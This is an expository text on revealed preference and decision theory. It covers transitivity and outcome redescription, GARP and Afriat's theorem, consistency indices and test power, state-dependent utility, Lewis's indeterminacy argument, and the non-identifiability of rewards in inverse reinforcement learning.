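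In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier tried to rescue transitivity without telling people what to care about. He proposed asking Maurice whether he prefers staying at home, having refused Rome, to going mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because if he stays at home instead of going mountaineering, the option he has refused is mountaineering, not Rome. But he can still have a preference about it. On the finer description, which includes what he refused, he ranks home (having refused Rome) above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to rank home (having refused Rome) above mountaineering. If he does, his preferences make sense. If he had never noticed the cycle, or doesn't care which option he refused, Dreier counts his preferences as irrational.

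Transitivity therefore still has content on this view, but an observer could not tell from any record of Maurice's choices whether he satisfies it, and would have to ask him.

Mamou argues that Dreier's test gives the wrong results. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But she gets homesick if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home. Nothing in this story suggests she would rather be at home than in the mountains, even if the option she had refused was Rome. She therefore fails the test, although her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

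The example is a reason not to ask everyone about home, but Mauricette's preferences depend on what "Rome" includes. If we split that outcome instead, she ranks Rome (having refused the mountains) first, then the mountains, then home, then Rome (having refused home). The matching question for her is whether she prefers the mountains to a Rome trip taken instead of staying at home, and she does. Mamou anticipates an extension like this, in which the agent considers every such comparison, and objects that it is too demanding. With three options there are six combinations of an option and a refused alternative, so there are 15 comparisons instead of three. With ten options there are 90 combinations and 4,005 comparisons.

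Mamou also describes Alanis, who resembles Mauricette but prefers staying home (having refused Rome) to mountaineering, because she is so relieved not to be homesick. She passes Dreier's original test, but her feelings about Rome still explain her cycle. So a person's answer to one hypothetical question may be evidence about why she chooses as she does, but it isn't conclusive.

Mamou replies to Broome that the distinctions the agent makes limit how outcomes can be described. Savage required the description of a decision to "leave no relevant aspect undescribed", and what is relevant depends on what the agent cares about. If Maurice cares about cowardice, the two ways of staying at home are different outcomes; otherwise they are the same outcome, and his preferences violate transitivity. Decision theory takes the description as given and provides no way to judge whether it is legitimate.

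As a theory of rationality, this may permit too much. Herb really feels differently about Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, so his preferences seem to count as rational under it. Filipović argues that every attempt to limit redescription is either too permissive or unjustified. He suggests giving up finer descriptions altogether and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains.

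Mamou's answer is more promising for determining what an agent prefers, because it allows a redescription to be wrong about the agent. If cowardice explains Maurice's choices, he should be willing to stay at home when an avalanche warning makes refusing the mountains prudent rather than cowardly. If he still insisted on going, we would have reason to doubt the explanation, even though the split outcomes fitted all three of his original choices.

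### Redescribing the Allais choices

Counting regret as part of the outcome, which reconciles the Allais choices with the axioms, is also a way of splitting outcomes. Most of the work is done by ticket 1, with which lottery B pays nothing and lottery A would have paid $1 million. Call this outcome "nothing, after refusing a certain million", and give it a lower utility than simply winning nothing. For example, let $0 have utility 0, $1 million have 1, $5 million have 1.2, and nothing after refusing a certain million have −3. The expected utilities are then:

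- A: 1
- B: 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−3) = 0.98
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.12

So A beats B and D beats C, which matches many people's preferences. The earlier contradiction disappears because it relied on ticket 1 having the same utility in B as in D.

Someone with the opposite preferences, for B over A and C over D, would also violate independence under the original description of the outcomes. We can fit those choices too, by assigning a *higher* utility to winning nothing after refusing a certain million than to winning nothing otherwise, perhaps because the person is proud of having been bold. Once we treat these as two different outcomes, expected utility is compatible with every combination of answers to the two questions.

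But the regret explanation makes a testable prediction. Someone who chooses D and wins nothing will usually have drawn a ticket from 12 to 100, and C would have paid nothing on those tickets either. Unless she learns the number, she needn't think she missed out on $1 million because of her choice. Suppose the organisers promise to show her the ticket. If it is ticket 1, she will know that C would have paid $1 million. If this would hurt as much as losing with B, the expected utility of D falls to 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09, and she should switch to C.

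If she stuck with D, a defender of the regret explanation could say that she regrets only turning down a certainty. This would add a distinction to make the explanation fit her choice, and we would need other evidence that she draws it.

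## When choices can contradict utility maximisation

Any choices can be reconciled with utility maximisation if outcomes are split so finely that none appears in two offers. Economists who test the theory on shoppers prevent this by fixing in advance what counts as the same option. They treat a kilo of plums as the same option whatever it costs and whatever else is on the stall. The same option then appears on different menus (the sets of options available at one time), so a shopper's choice from one menu can conflict with her choice from another.

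### Two purchases that no increasing utility fits

Suppose Nadia buys plums and cherries from a stall that sells any weight of either. In week 1, plums cost 2 a kilo and cherries cost 1, and she buys 2 kilos of plums and 1 of cherries. In week 2 the prices have swapped, and she buys 1 kilo of plums and 2 of cherries. If we write each bundle with the plums first, the costs are:

| | Cost of (2, 1) | Cost of (1, 2) |
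| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1, prices (2, 1) | 5 (bought) | 4 |
| Week 2, prices (1, 2) | 4 | 5 (bought) |

In each week, she could have bought the other week's bundle and kept some money. In week 1, she could have bought (1, 2) and spent the remaining 1 on another kilo of cherries, for a total of (1, 3). So if she maximises a function u, then u(2, 1) ≥ u(1, 3). Suppose u is also strictly increasing, meaning that more of one fruit and no less of the other gets a higher number. Then u(1, 3) > u(1, 2), so u(2, 1) > u(1, 2). But in week 2 she could have had (3, 1), so by the same reasoning u(1, 2) > u(2, 1), and no function satisfies both inequalities.

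This argument needs the assumption that more is better. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a constant function fits any purchases. A labelling function would also fit Nadia's purchases if it could treat "(2, 1) at week 1's prices" and "(2, 1) at week 2's prices" as different options. The test excludes both by requiring one increasing function on bundles.

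The argument also depends on Nadia having a use for the money she could have saved. Dziewulski and colleagues describe a shopper with 3 to spend on two goods sold only in whole units. She buys one unit of the good that costs 3 rather than the one that costs 2, and when the prices swap she again buys the more expensive one. The leftover 1 would have bought nothing, so a function that counts units fits both purchases. If she could have spent the leftover on something divisible that she wanted, the purchases would contradict utility maximisation.

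### From Samuelson's axiom to Afriat's theorem

When Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938, he proposed a rule against conflicts like Nadia's, the weak axiom. Buying x reveals a preference for x over y if y cost no more at the time, and a strict preference if y cost less. Under the weak axiom, a shopper whose purchases reveal a preference for x over a different bundle y must never reveal a preference for y over x.

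With two goods, checking pairs of purchases in this way is enough. With three, a shopper can contradict herself without any two of her purchases conflicting:

| Week | Price of plums | Price of cherries | Price of figs | Purchase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 kilo of plums |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 kilo of cherries |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 kilo of figs |

These purchases reveal strict preferences for plums over cherries, cherries over figs, and figs over plums. But weeks 1 and 2 don't conflict with each other, because in week 2 a kilo of plums cost more than she spent. The other pairs of weeks don't conflict either, for the same reason.

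In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended Samuelson's axiom to cycles of any length. Most tests now use a slightly weaker condition, the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Under GARP, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from bundle x to bundle y, no purchase reveals a strict preference for y over x. Anyone who maximises an increasing utility function satisfies GARP, because utility never rises along such a chain and the last bundle therefore can't be strictly better than the first.

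Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, explain that Samuelson and Houthakker assumed an observer who knew what the shopper would buy at every price and income. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a result for the finite records that observers really have. Write pₜ for the prices in week t, xₜ for the bundle bought that week, and pₜ·x for the cost of a bundle x at those prices. If the purchases satisfy GARP, there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of weeks s and t,

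uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought in week t, and λₜ is the value of an extra unit of money that week. So a bundle that would have cost 1 more than the one she bought can be better by at most λₜ, and one that would have cost 1 less must be worse by at least λₜ. For Nadia's plums and cherries, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Each utility would have to be lower than the other, so no such numbers exist.

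Now reverse her purchases, so that she buys (1, 2) in week 1 and (2, 1) in week 2. She spends 4 each time, and the other bundle would have cost 5, so neither purchase reveals a preference for one of these bundles over the other. The inequalities become u₂ ≤ u₁ + λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + λ₂, which hold if both utilities are 4 and both λs are 1. Afriat's method then gives every bundle x the lowest value that any week's inequality allows:

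U(x) = the minimum over t of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Let the utility *U* of *a* kilos of plums and *b* kilos of cherries be the smaller of 2*a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*. Both of Nadia's purchases have a utility of 4. Every bundle she could afford had 2*a* + *b* ≤ 4 in week 1 and *a* + 2*b* ≤ 4 in week 2, so none had a utility above 4. She therefore maximised *U* both times.

Afriat's function is also continuous and concave. Concave roughly means that the function never ranks a mixture of two bundles below both of them. If any preferences fit Nadia's purchases and never leave her fully satisfied, then a continuous, concave and strictly increasing function also fits those purchases, without further assumptions about her preferences. So when each good has a fixed price per kilo, no record of purchases can show that a shopper's preferences lack these properties.

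Passing the test shows that some ordering of bundles fits these purchases, but Nadia may never have used that ordering or any other. Suppose she always spends half her money on each fruit, a rule she can follow without comparing bundles. With 4 to spend each week, she spends 2 on plums and 2 on cherries, which produces exactly the two consistent purchases. She would pass the test at any prices, because someone maximising the product ab would also spend half on each fruit.

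### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

One mistake in a hundred purchases can make a shopper's choices violate GARP, so economists also measure how serious the violations are. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) does this by ignoring small savings. A purchase of x counts as revealing a preference for x over y only if y cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The index is the largest e at which the choices satisfy GARP.

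In each of the two weeks Nadia contradicted herself, she spent 5 when the other bundle cost 4. If e is above 0.8, 5e is more than 4, so both purchases still reveal strict preferences. At e = 0.8, 5e equals 4 and the purchases reveal only weak preferences, which GARP allows, so her index is 0.8. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, interprets the shortfall from 1 as waste, so Nadia is behaving like someone who wastes up to 20% of her money.

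Other indices give quite different numbers for the same two purchases:

| Index | What it measures | Nadia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCEI | The efficiency level at which the violations disappear | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks | The largest share of her choices that are consistent with each other | 0.5 |
| Money pump | What a trader could gain from her cycle, as a share of her spending | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost | The cheapest set of comparisons to ignore, as a share of her spending | 0.1 |

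The trader in the money pump would buy each bundle in the week when it costs 4 and sell it to Nadia for the 5 she paid, gaining 2 in total from her spending of 10. The Houtman–Maks index would still be 0.5 if she had overspent by only a penny, which is why Varian objects to it.

He calculated efficiency scores for 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, milk and admission to dances. Over seven weeks, experimenters doubled or halved the prices of groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP, but eight of them scored at least 0.91, and the ninth scored 0.81. Varian suggested a cut-off of 0.95, "perhaps for sentimental reasons", since statisticians often use 95% thresholds, but no cut-off follows from a theory of choice.

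People are more likely to violate GARP when they make more choices. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, report that only 20 of 154 people in an investment experiment satisfied GARP over 50 choices, and that the mean CCEI was 0.87. They then trained a forecasting model on simulated purchases that all satisfied GARP. This reduced its errors in predicting the real participants' choices by 31% for the next choice and by 17–18% over longer horizons. So assuming that people maximise utility can help predict their choices, even when those choices are not fully consistent with that assumption.

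### Tests that almost anyone would pass

Some records can't contain a violation, however the shopper behaves. If prices stay at 2 and 1 and only Nadia's income varies, one bundle can be revealed preferred to another only if it costs at least as much, and strictly preferred only if it costs more. The last bundle in a chain of revealed preferences therefore can't cost more than the first, so it can't be strictly revealed preferred to it, and GARP holds. Nadia could buy only plums when she has 10 to spend, only cherries when she has 9 and only plums again when she has 8, and still pass.

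Choices can violate utility maximisation only if two budgets cross, so that each includes some bundles the other leaves out. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, note that tests on annual household data can be weak because incomes grow over time while relative prices stay fairly stable.

A GARP test may be weak even when the budgets cross. When Nadia has 5 to spend in each week, she violates GARP only if she buys more than 1⅔ kilos of plums in week 1 and more than 1⅔ kilos of cherries in week 2. A shopper who spent all her money but chose each bundle at random would have a one in three chance of each, so she would pass eight times out of nine. We would therefore learn little about Nadia from her passing.

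Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, turned this comparison into a general method that measures a test's power by the share of random choosers who fail it. Andreoni and colleagues applied it to two experiments. In one, people divided money between themselves and somebody else at various rates of exchange. In the other, they chose gambles and could trade a larger prize for a better chance of winning.

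| Experiment | Random choosers who fail | Participants who fail | Predictive success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dividing money | 75% | 9% | 0.66 |
| Gambles | 91% | 44% | 0.47 |

Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a measure called predictive success, which is the share of participants who pass a test minus the share of random choosers who pass it. By this measure, utility maximisation does better in the money experiment than in the gambling experiment, although random choosers fail the gambling test more often.

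Andreoni and colleagues object that real people who don't maximise utility needn't choose at random. If their choices cluster far from where the budgets cross, a test that can detect random choosers may never detect them. They suggest constructing imaginary participants by combining different people's actual choices. In one of their examples, with two people and two budgets, a quarter of the combinations violate GARP. In another, with the same budgets but different choices, none do. Bronars's method gives about 12% for both, because it uses only the budgets.

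Crawford and Tian (2026) proved in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* that, for a fixed number of purchases, the share of possible behaviour that violates GARP shrinks exponentially as the number of goods grows, provided that relative prices keep varying but don't become extreme. The test therefore becomes easier to pass with more goods. In their illustration with two budgets, 82% of possible behaviour passes with two goods and about 95% with three.

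A shopper's choices can complete a cycle only if, at some point, she tilts her spending towards particular goods. Most ways of dividing a budget among many goods spread the money too thinly to do this. Crawford and Tian compare this to tossing coins, where getting nearly all heads becomes very unlikely as the number of tosses grows.

They also ran simulations with price variation based on grocery purchases by 2,100 households in the Denver area. With 10 purchases, more than 90% of random behaviour passed once there were 9 goods, and 99.96% passed with 24 goods. Doubling the purchases to 20 raised the number of goods at which more than 90% passed only to 13. Even with 50 purchases, 95% of random behaviour passed at 20 goods.

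A stricter theory makes the test harder to pass by chance. Suppose the 24 goods form six groups of four, and the shopper's preferences within each group don't depend on what she buys from the others. At most 7% of random behaviour is then consistent with the theory. But a shopper who fails this test may still be maximising a utility function in which her preferences within some group do depend on what she buys from the others.

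Describing purchases in more detail therefore tends to weaken the test, even if the shopper cares about every detail. Labelling each bundle with its prices guarantees that her choices will pass, and splitting plums into ten varieties has a similar effect if the record is short, although it doesn't guarantee a pass.

### The same people in the laboratory and the supermarket

Economists have used consistency scores to measure how well people make decisions, and researchers have given GARP tests to schoolchildren, drunk adults and language models. Andreoni and colleagues mention that even very drunk participants made fairly consistent choices, which is a reason to doubt that the scores measure good judgement in general.

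*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the consistency scores of 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China across two settings. In an experiment, each person made 22 choices about how to divide 100 tokens between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. The exchange rates between tokens and cash varied. The second setting was the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over two years, added up by month to give 24 choices between the two goods.

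| | Experiment | Supermarket |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with no violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Simulated random choosers with a CCEI above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People who chose more consistently than chance would explain | 77% | 23% |

People who were more consistent in the experiment were not noticeably more consistent in the supermarket, with correlations close to zero on all four indices. Both tests had enough power to catch most random choosers, so weak tests don't explain the lack of correlation. In a further experiment, 302 other customers chose between gambles, shared money with a stranger, and divided a budget between ham and tomatoes. Their consistency carried over somewhat between these tasks, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.41.

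The last row of the table uses a method from *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021), which assumes that a shopper is choosing at random unless her record shows otherwise. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares among their budgets thousands of times, and counted the person as approximately maximising utility if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. By this standard the two settings differ greatly, even though their average CCEIs are almost the same. So a CCEI of 0.94 can be good evidence of utility maximisation in one setting and poor evidence in another.

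Some of the supermarket violations may be due to changing tastes. Chen and colleagues found that customers favoured vegetables more in spring. If a shopper's tastes change with the seasons, one utility function may fit her spring purchases and another her autumn purchases, while none fits the whole year. The researchers also had to work out each person's budgets from average prices, which could create violations that the shopper never committed.

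Consistent choices in the experiment may come partly from habit. About a quarter of the participants in the second experiment picked options near the middle when choosing between gambles at nearly equal prices. Of these, 45% also did so when sharing money, compared with 20% of the others. A utility function could fit this behaviour in each task, but Chen and colleagues think people more likely applied the same rule of thumb to two similar screens. They cite evidence that people whose choices fit a utility function often rely on such rules.

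### The last apple

The test can also be run without prices. In 1966 Marcel Richter proved a similar theorem for menus of any kind, using a condition called the congruence axiom. The theorem assumes that the record lists every option the agent would accept from each menu, so the agent reveals a strict preference for x over y when both are on the menu and only x is listed. A complete and transitive ranking explains the whole record exactly when no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. Nadia's choices of outings could be tested this way if she faced enough overlapping sets of them.

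Amartya Sen described a diner who would violate this condition. When one apple is left in the fruit basket, she takes nothing, because she doesn't want to take the last one. When there are two, she takes one. If the options are "this apple", "the other apple" and "nothing", she ranks "nothing" above "this apple" in the first case and below it in the second. No utility function on those options fits both choices, yet she seems polite rather than irrational.

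Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". The diner example supports his conclusion if a violation of consistency is meant to show that someone is irrational. Mathematically, her choices still rule out every utility function on those three options, but we can't tell from them alone whether she lacks stable preferences or the list of options omits something she cares about.

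A menu can also affect a choice by providing information. In an example that goes back to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but a kitchen that serves them can probably cook a good steak. His tastes may stay the same while only his beliefs about the steak change.

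As with Maurice's holidays, we can restore a utility function in both cases by splitting an outcome. We can distinguish the last apple from other apples, and a well-cooked steak from a badly cooked one. Here too, further choices can test the explanation. If the diner is being polite, she should be willing to take the last apple once her host mentions another basket in the kitchen.

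## Why many utility functions fit the same choices

If choices pass every test of consistency, at least one utility function fits them, and usually many do. Some of these functions represent the same preferences, so it doesn't matter which one we use. For example, utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 for Nadia's outings represent the same preferences over lotteries as 80, 50 and −20. Others represent different preferences but lead to the same choices, so the choices alone can't show which preferences the agent has. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. How serious it is depends on what the observer already knows about the agent's beliefs and how well she chooses.

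### Known beliefs and perfect choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out a reward function from the behaviour of an agent that maximises it. Engineers are interested in it because people can often demonstrate a task more easily than specify it. In *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) introduced some of the first algorithms for inferring rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, and described the set of all rewards that would make its policy optimal. This set always includes any constant reward, such as 0 for everything, because a constant reward fits whatever the agent does. To avoid that answer, they looked for a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives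 by a wide margin, and they preferred small rewards to large ones. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, these are heuristics for choosing among rewards that already fit the data.

Plenty of rewards remain even without the constant ones. Suppose a robot starts in a hall. It can enter the study, which ends the episode, or the kitchen, from which it can go on to a charger, which also ends the episode. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. The robot goes through the kitchen to the charger. Here are three rewards that fit:

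| Move | Charger reward | Kitchen reward | Charger-or-study reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hall to kitchen | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Kitchen to charger | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Kitchen back to hall | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Hall to study | −100 | −100 | 8 |
| Total for the robot's route | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With the charger reward, the robot seems to want to reach the charger. With the kitchen reward, it seems to like entering the kitchen and dislike turning back. But any complete route from the hall has the same total under both rewards. We can get the kitchen reward from the charger reward by potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ to each place and adds 0.9Φ(new place) − Φ(old place) to the reward for each move. Here Φ is 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. The robot loses on leaving the kitchen whatever it gained by entering. So the two rewards represent the same preferences over routes from the hall and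 differ only in how they divide each total among the steps.

The charger-or-study reward represents different preferences from the charger reward. If someone removed the charger, a robot with the charger-or-study reward would go to the study, while a robot with the charger reward would do almost anything else. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, an observer who knows every optimal action in every state can narrow the reward down only to those that make exactly these actions optimal. The observer learns what the agent ranks first in each situation but very little about how it ranks the rest.

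Different rewards can also fit the same behaviour when an action's outcome is random. Suppose the robot can press a button that opens either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Pressing it is worth 10 on average if the reward is 10 for either door, or if it is 20 for the left door and 0 for the right. No behaviour in this building can distinguish the two rewards. But in a building where the button always opens the right door, pressing it is worth 10 under the first reward and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that this can happen wherever an action's effects have different probabilities in the new building. Whatever values we choose for those actions, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly will produce them.

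An engineer who only wants a second robot to do as well as the first in the same building can use any reward that makes the first robot's actions, and no others, optimal. The differences between these rewards matter to someone who wants to know what the first robot would do elsewhere, or what it prefers.

### Trading belief against desire

An observer who doesn't know what the agent believes faces a further problem. Suppose Nadia is indifferent between winning £10 if it rains on Saturday and winning £10 if it stays dry, and the same goes for every other sum. The obvious conclusion is that she thinks rain is 50% likely. But she may think it is 80% likely, and get less out of money on a wet day because the places where she would like to spend it are closed. Suppose that winning nothing has a utility of 0:

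| | Probability of rain | Utility of £10 in rain | Utility of £10 when dry | Bet on rain | Bet on dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money matters equally | 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 | 0.5 × 8 = 4 |
| Money matters more when dry | 0.8 | 5 | 20 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

The bottom row multiplies the original utility by 0.625 in rain and by 2.5 in dry weather. For a bet that pays x if it rains and y if it doesn't,

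0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y) = 0.8 × 0.625u(x) + 0.2 × 2.5u(y).

Both rows therefore give every possible bet the same expected utility, so no choice among bets on the weather can tell them apart. As Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, shows, the same trick works for any number of states and almost any probabilities. If p is the original probability function and q is another that gives every state some chance, then

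p(s)u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)]u(x).

We can replace p with q if we multiply the utility in each state s by p(s)/q(s). A utility that varies with the state in this way is called state-dependent.

In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with currencies. Suppose there are two possible states. In one, a euro buys a dollar, and in the other it buys only half a dollar. Suppose also that someone who values money in proportion to its amount is indifferent between winning a euro in one state and winning a euro in the other. If we assume that a euro is worth the same to her in both states, we conclude that she thinks them equally likely. If we assume instead that a dollar is worth the same in both, we conclude that she gives the first state a probability of 1/3, because a 1/3 chance of a dollar is worth as much as a 2/3 chance of half a dollar. Both conclusions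 fit the same choices, and they differ only because we assumed a constant value for a different currency.

This is compatible with Savage's theorem. Preferences that satisfy his axioms determine a unique probability function, but it is unique only among representations whose utilities don't depend on the state. The axioms exclude some kinds of dependence. State neutrality, for example, doesn't allow Nadia to prefer £10 to £5 when it is dry and £5 to £10 when it rains, but it does allow the difference between £5 and £10 to matter four times as much to her when it is dry. Her preferences among bets are the same on both rows of the table, so if they satisfy the axioms on one row, they satisfy them on the other. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, calls state-independent utility a convention. It is convenient, but an observer who uses it to infer Nadia's beliefs is also assuming something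 about her desires.

### Lewis's argument

In the weather example, the observer knew which bets Nadia would accept. David Lewis argued in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) that even knowing everything an agent would do after every possible course of experience would not determine the agent's beliefs and desires. His argument is very short, and Elliott fills in the details in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* (2021).

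To adapt it to Nadia, imagine a planet so far away that no signal from it can ever reach her. Whether anything lives there makes no difference to what she sees or to what she can do. Here are two attributions of belief and desire, with a probability and then a desirability in each cell:

| Outing | Life on the planet? | Nadia hopes for life | Nadia hopes for none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Museum | Yes | 0.30, 8 | 0.10, 4 |
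| Museum | No | 0.10, 4 | 0.30, 8 |
| Beach | Yes | 0.45, 11 | 0.15, 7 |
| Beach | No | 0.15, 7 | 0.45, 11 |

On one attribution she hopes for life and thinks it 75% likely, and on the other she hopes for none and thinks life 25% likely. On both, the museum has an average desirability of 7 and the beach has 10, so she goes to the beach. New experiences don't help us choose between the attributions, because nothing she could see favours life on the planet over its absence. We could split the rows further according to everything she might see, and make the same swap within each part. Her behaviour would then match both attributions for the rest of her life, whatever happened to her.

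Schwarz's *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* gives a stranger example, in which someone's behaviour fits the hypothesis that she is certain all unobserved emeralds are blue. Lewis would have excluded this hypothesis by requiring us to attribute to people the beliefs and desires that would make sense for someone who had lived their life. This rules out the blue emeralds, since anyone who has seen only green ones would have no reason to expect blue. It helps less with the distant planet, because a sensible person could hope for either answer and could think life there likely or unlikely.

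Lewis's argument seems to conflict with the representation theorems, which many people take to show that choices can reveal both beliefs and desires. Schwarz traces the conflict to the acts that Savage's theory allows. We could learn something about Nadia's opinion by seeing whether she would take a bet that pays £10 if there is life on the planet. Savage's acts include such a bet, but in reality nobody could settle it.

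Elliott thinks the problem would remain however many acts were available. The theorems start from a complete preference ranking, including comparisons between options the agent would never choose. From Nadia's behaviour, we learn only which option she ranks first given her evidence. Suppose she prefers the beach to the museum, the museum to the cinema, and the cinema to the launderette. To learn by Lewis's method how she ranks the cinema against the launderette, we would have to give her evidence that told her only that she would go to one or the other. Experience always tells her more than that. She might read a notice on the museum door or hear that the beach is flooded, and such news could also change how she feels about the cinema.

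We could instead ask what she would do if the cinema and the launderette were her only options, but her choice would reveal what she preferred after noticing the restriction, rather than what she prefers now. She can't respond to the restriction without noticing it, and noticing it would change her beliefs. On an ordinary Saturday she has hundreds of options, including staying in bed and singing in the street. If all but two of them vanished, she would conclude that something extraordinary had happened, and she might pick the launderette because it seemed safer.

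Elliott concludes that the theorems are true but don't refute Lewis, because they derive beliefs and utilities from preferences, and we can't get the preferences from behaviour alone. He accepts that small restrictions are usually harmless. For example, closing the museum for a day is a good way to find out whether Nadia prefers the beach to the cinema. His objection is strongest against the enormous rankings that a theorem like Savage's requires.

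### Unknown rationality

So far the observer has assumed that the agent does what is best by her own standards. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) drops this assumption. It describes the agent as a reward function combined with a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her biases, blind spots and failures of foresight. The observer can learn only the policy that the two produce together.

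Suppose the observer knows the policy perfectly and can predict what she will do in every state. This still doesn't rule out any reward. For any reward we like, there is a planner that turns it into her policy, since one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward. These are three of the pairs that always fit:

| Planner | Reward | Resulting picture of the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
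| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else | She always does exactly what she wants |
| Indifferent: produces her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Perverse: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for everything else | She always does what she least wants |

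The rational planner's reward is a labelling function, this time paired with an account of how the person chooses.

We can also reverse any pair of planner and reward without changing the behaviour. Suppose a chess player wants to win but often blunders. If we reverse the sign of her reward, she wants to lose. If we also reverse her planner, so that for each reward it chooses the moves the old planner would have chosen for the opposite reward, she makes the same moves as before, but her blunders now count as successes and her good moves as mistakes.

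With the robots, a change of building could reveal the difference between two rewards, but more observation need not help here, because the pairs already agree about every state. This would be a serious problem for a machine that tried to help someone by inferring her reward from her behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the machine does, it will do badly under some reward that fits her behaviour. Its shortfall from the best policy for that reward will be at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have under any reward.

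Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring simpler hypotheses, and some researchers also use simplicity to measure how goal-directed an agent is. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and argue that simplicity doesn't favour the right pair.

The shortest program that prints a pair fitting the person's policy can be made to print the policy itself by adding a few lines that apply the planner to the reward. A few more lines, which give each of the policy's actions a reward of 1, make it print the rational planner and its labelling reward. That pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest one, and the same is true of the indifferent and perverse pairs. The number of extra lines depends on the programming language. Somebody could design a language in which the right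 pair is a single character and all the others are very long, but it would be an odd language, and its designer would have to know the right pair first.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, without claiming a proof, that the right pair is much more complex than these three because it would have to contain the exact details of every bias. In an experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity would not single out the right pair even if it were nearly as short as any other, which it might be if a person's policy is so intricate that the shortest description of it refers to her wants and biases. Reversing both signs takes only a few characters, so by this measure someone who wants to win at chess is about as simple as someone who wants to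 lose.

### Narrowing the possibilities

Watching an agent in several environments is the most direct way to distinguish rewards that fit its behaviour equally well in one. Removing the charger distinguishes a robot that would accept the study from one that wouldn't, and changing the button shows how much the robot values each door. For agents that make random errors of a known kind, mathematicians have proved that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or in one environment with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The observer has to assume that the agent wants the same things in every environment and understands how each one works. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so combining several kinds from that environment may add little.

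Errors can also be informative. A common assumption, known as Boltzmann rationality, is that an agent chooses x over y with probability

e^(βu(x)) / (e^(βu(x)) + e^(βu(y))),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. The logarithm of the odds of choosing x is then β[u(x) − u(y)]. Suppose Nadia chooses the beach over the museum 71% of the time, and the museum over the cinema 89% of the time. The logarithms of the odds are about 0.9 and 2.1, so the difference between the museum and the cinema is 7/3 of the difference between the beach and the museum. We got the same ratio earlier from her choices between lotteries. If she never made a mistake, we would learn only the order of the three outings.

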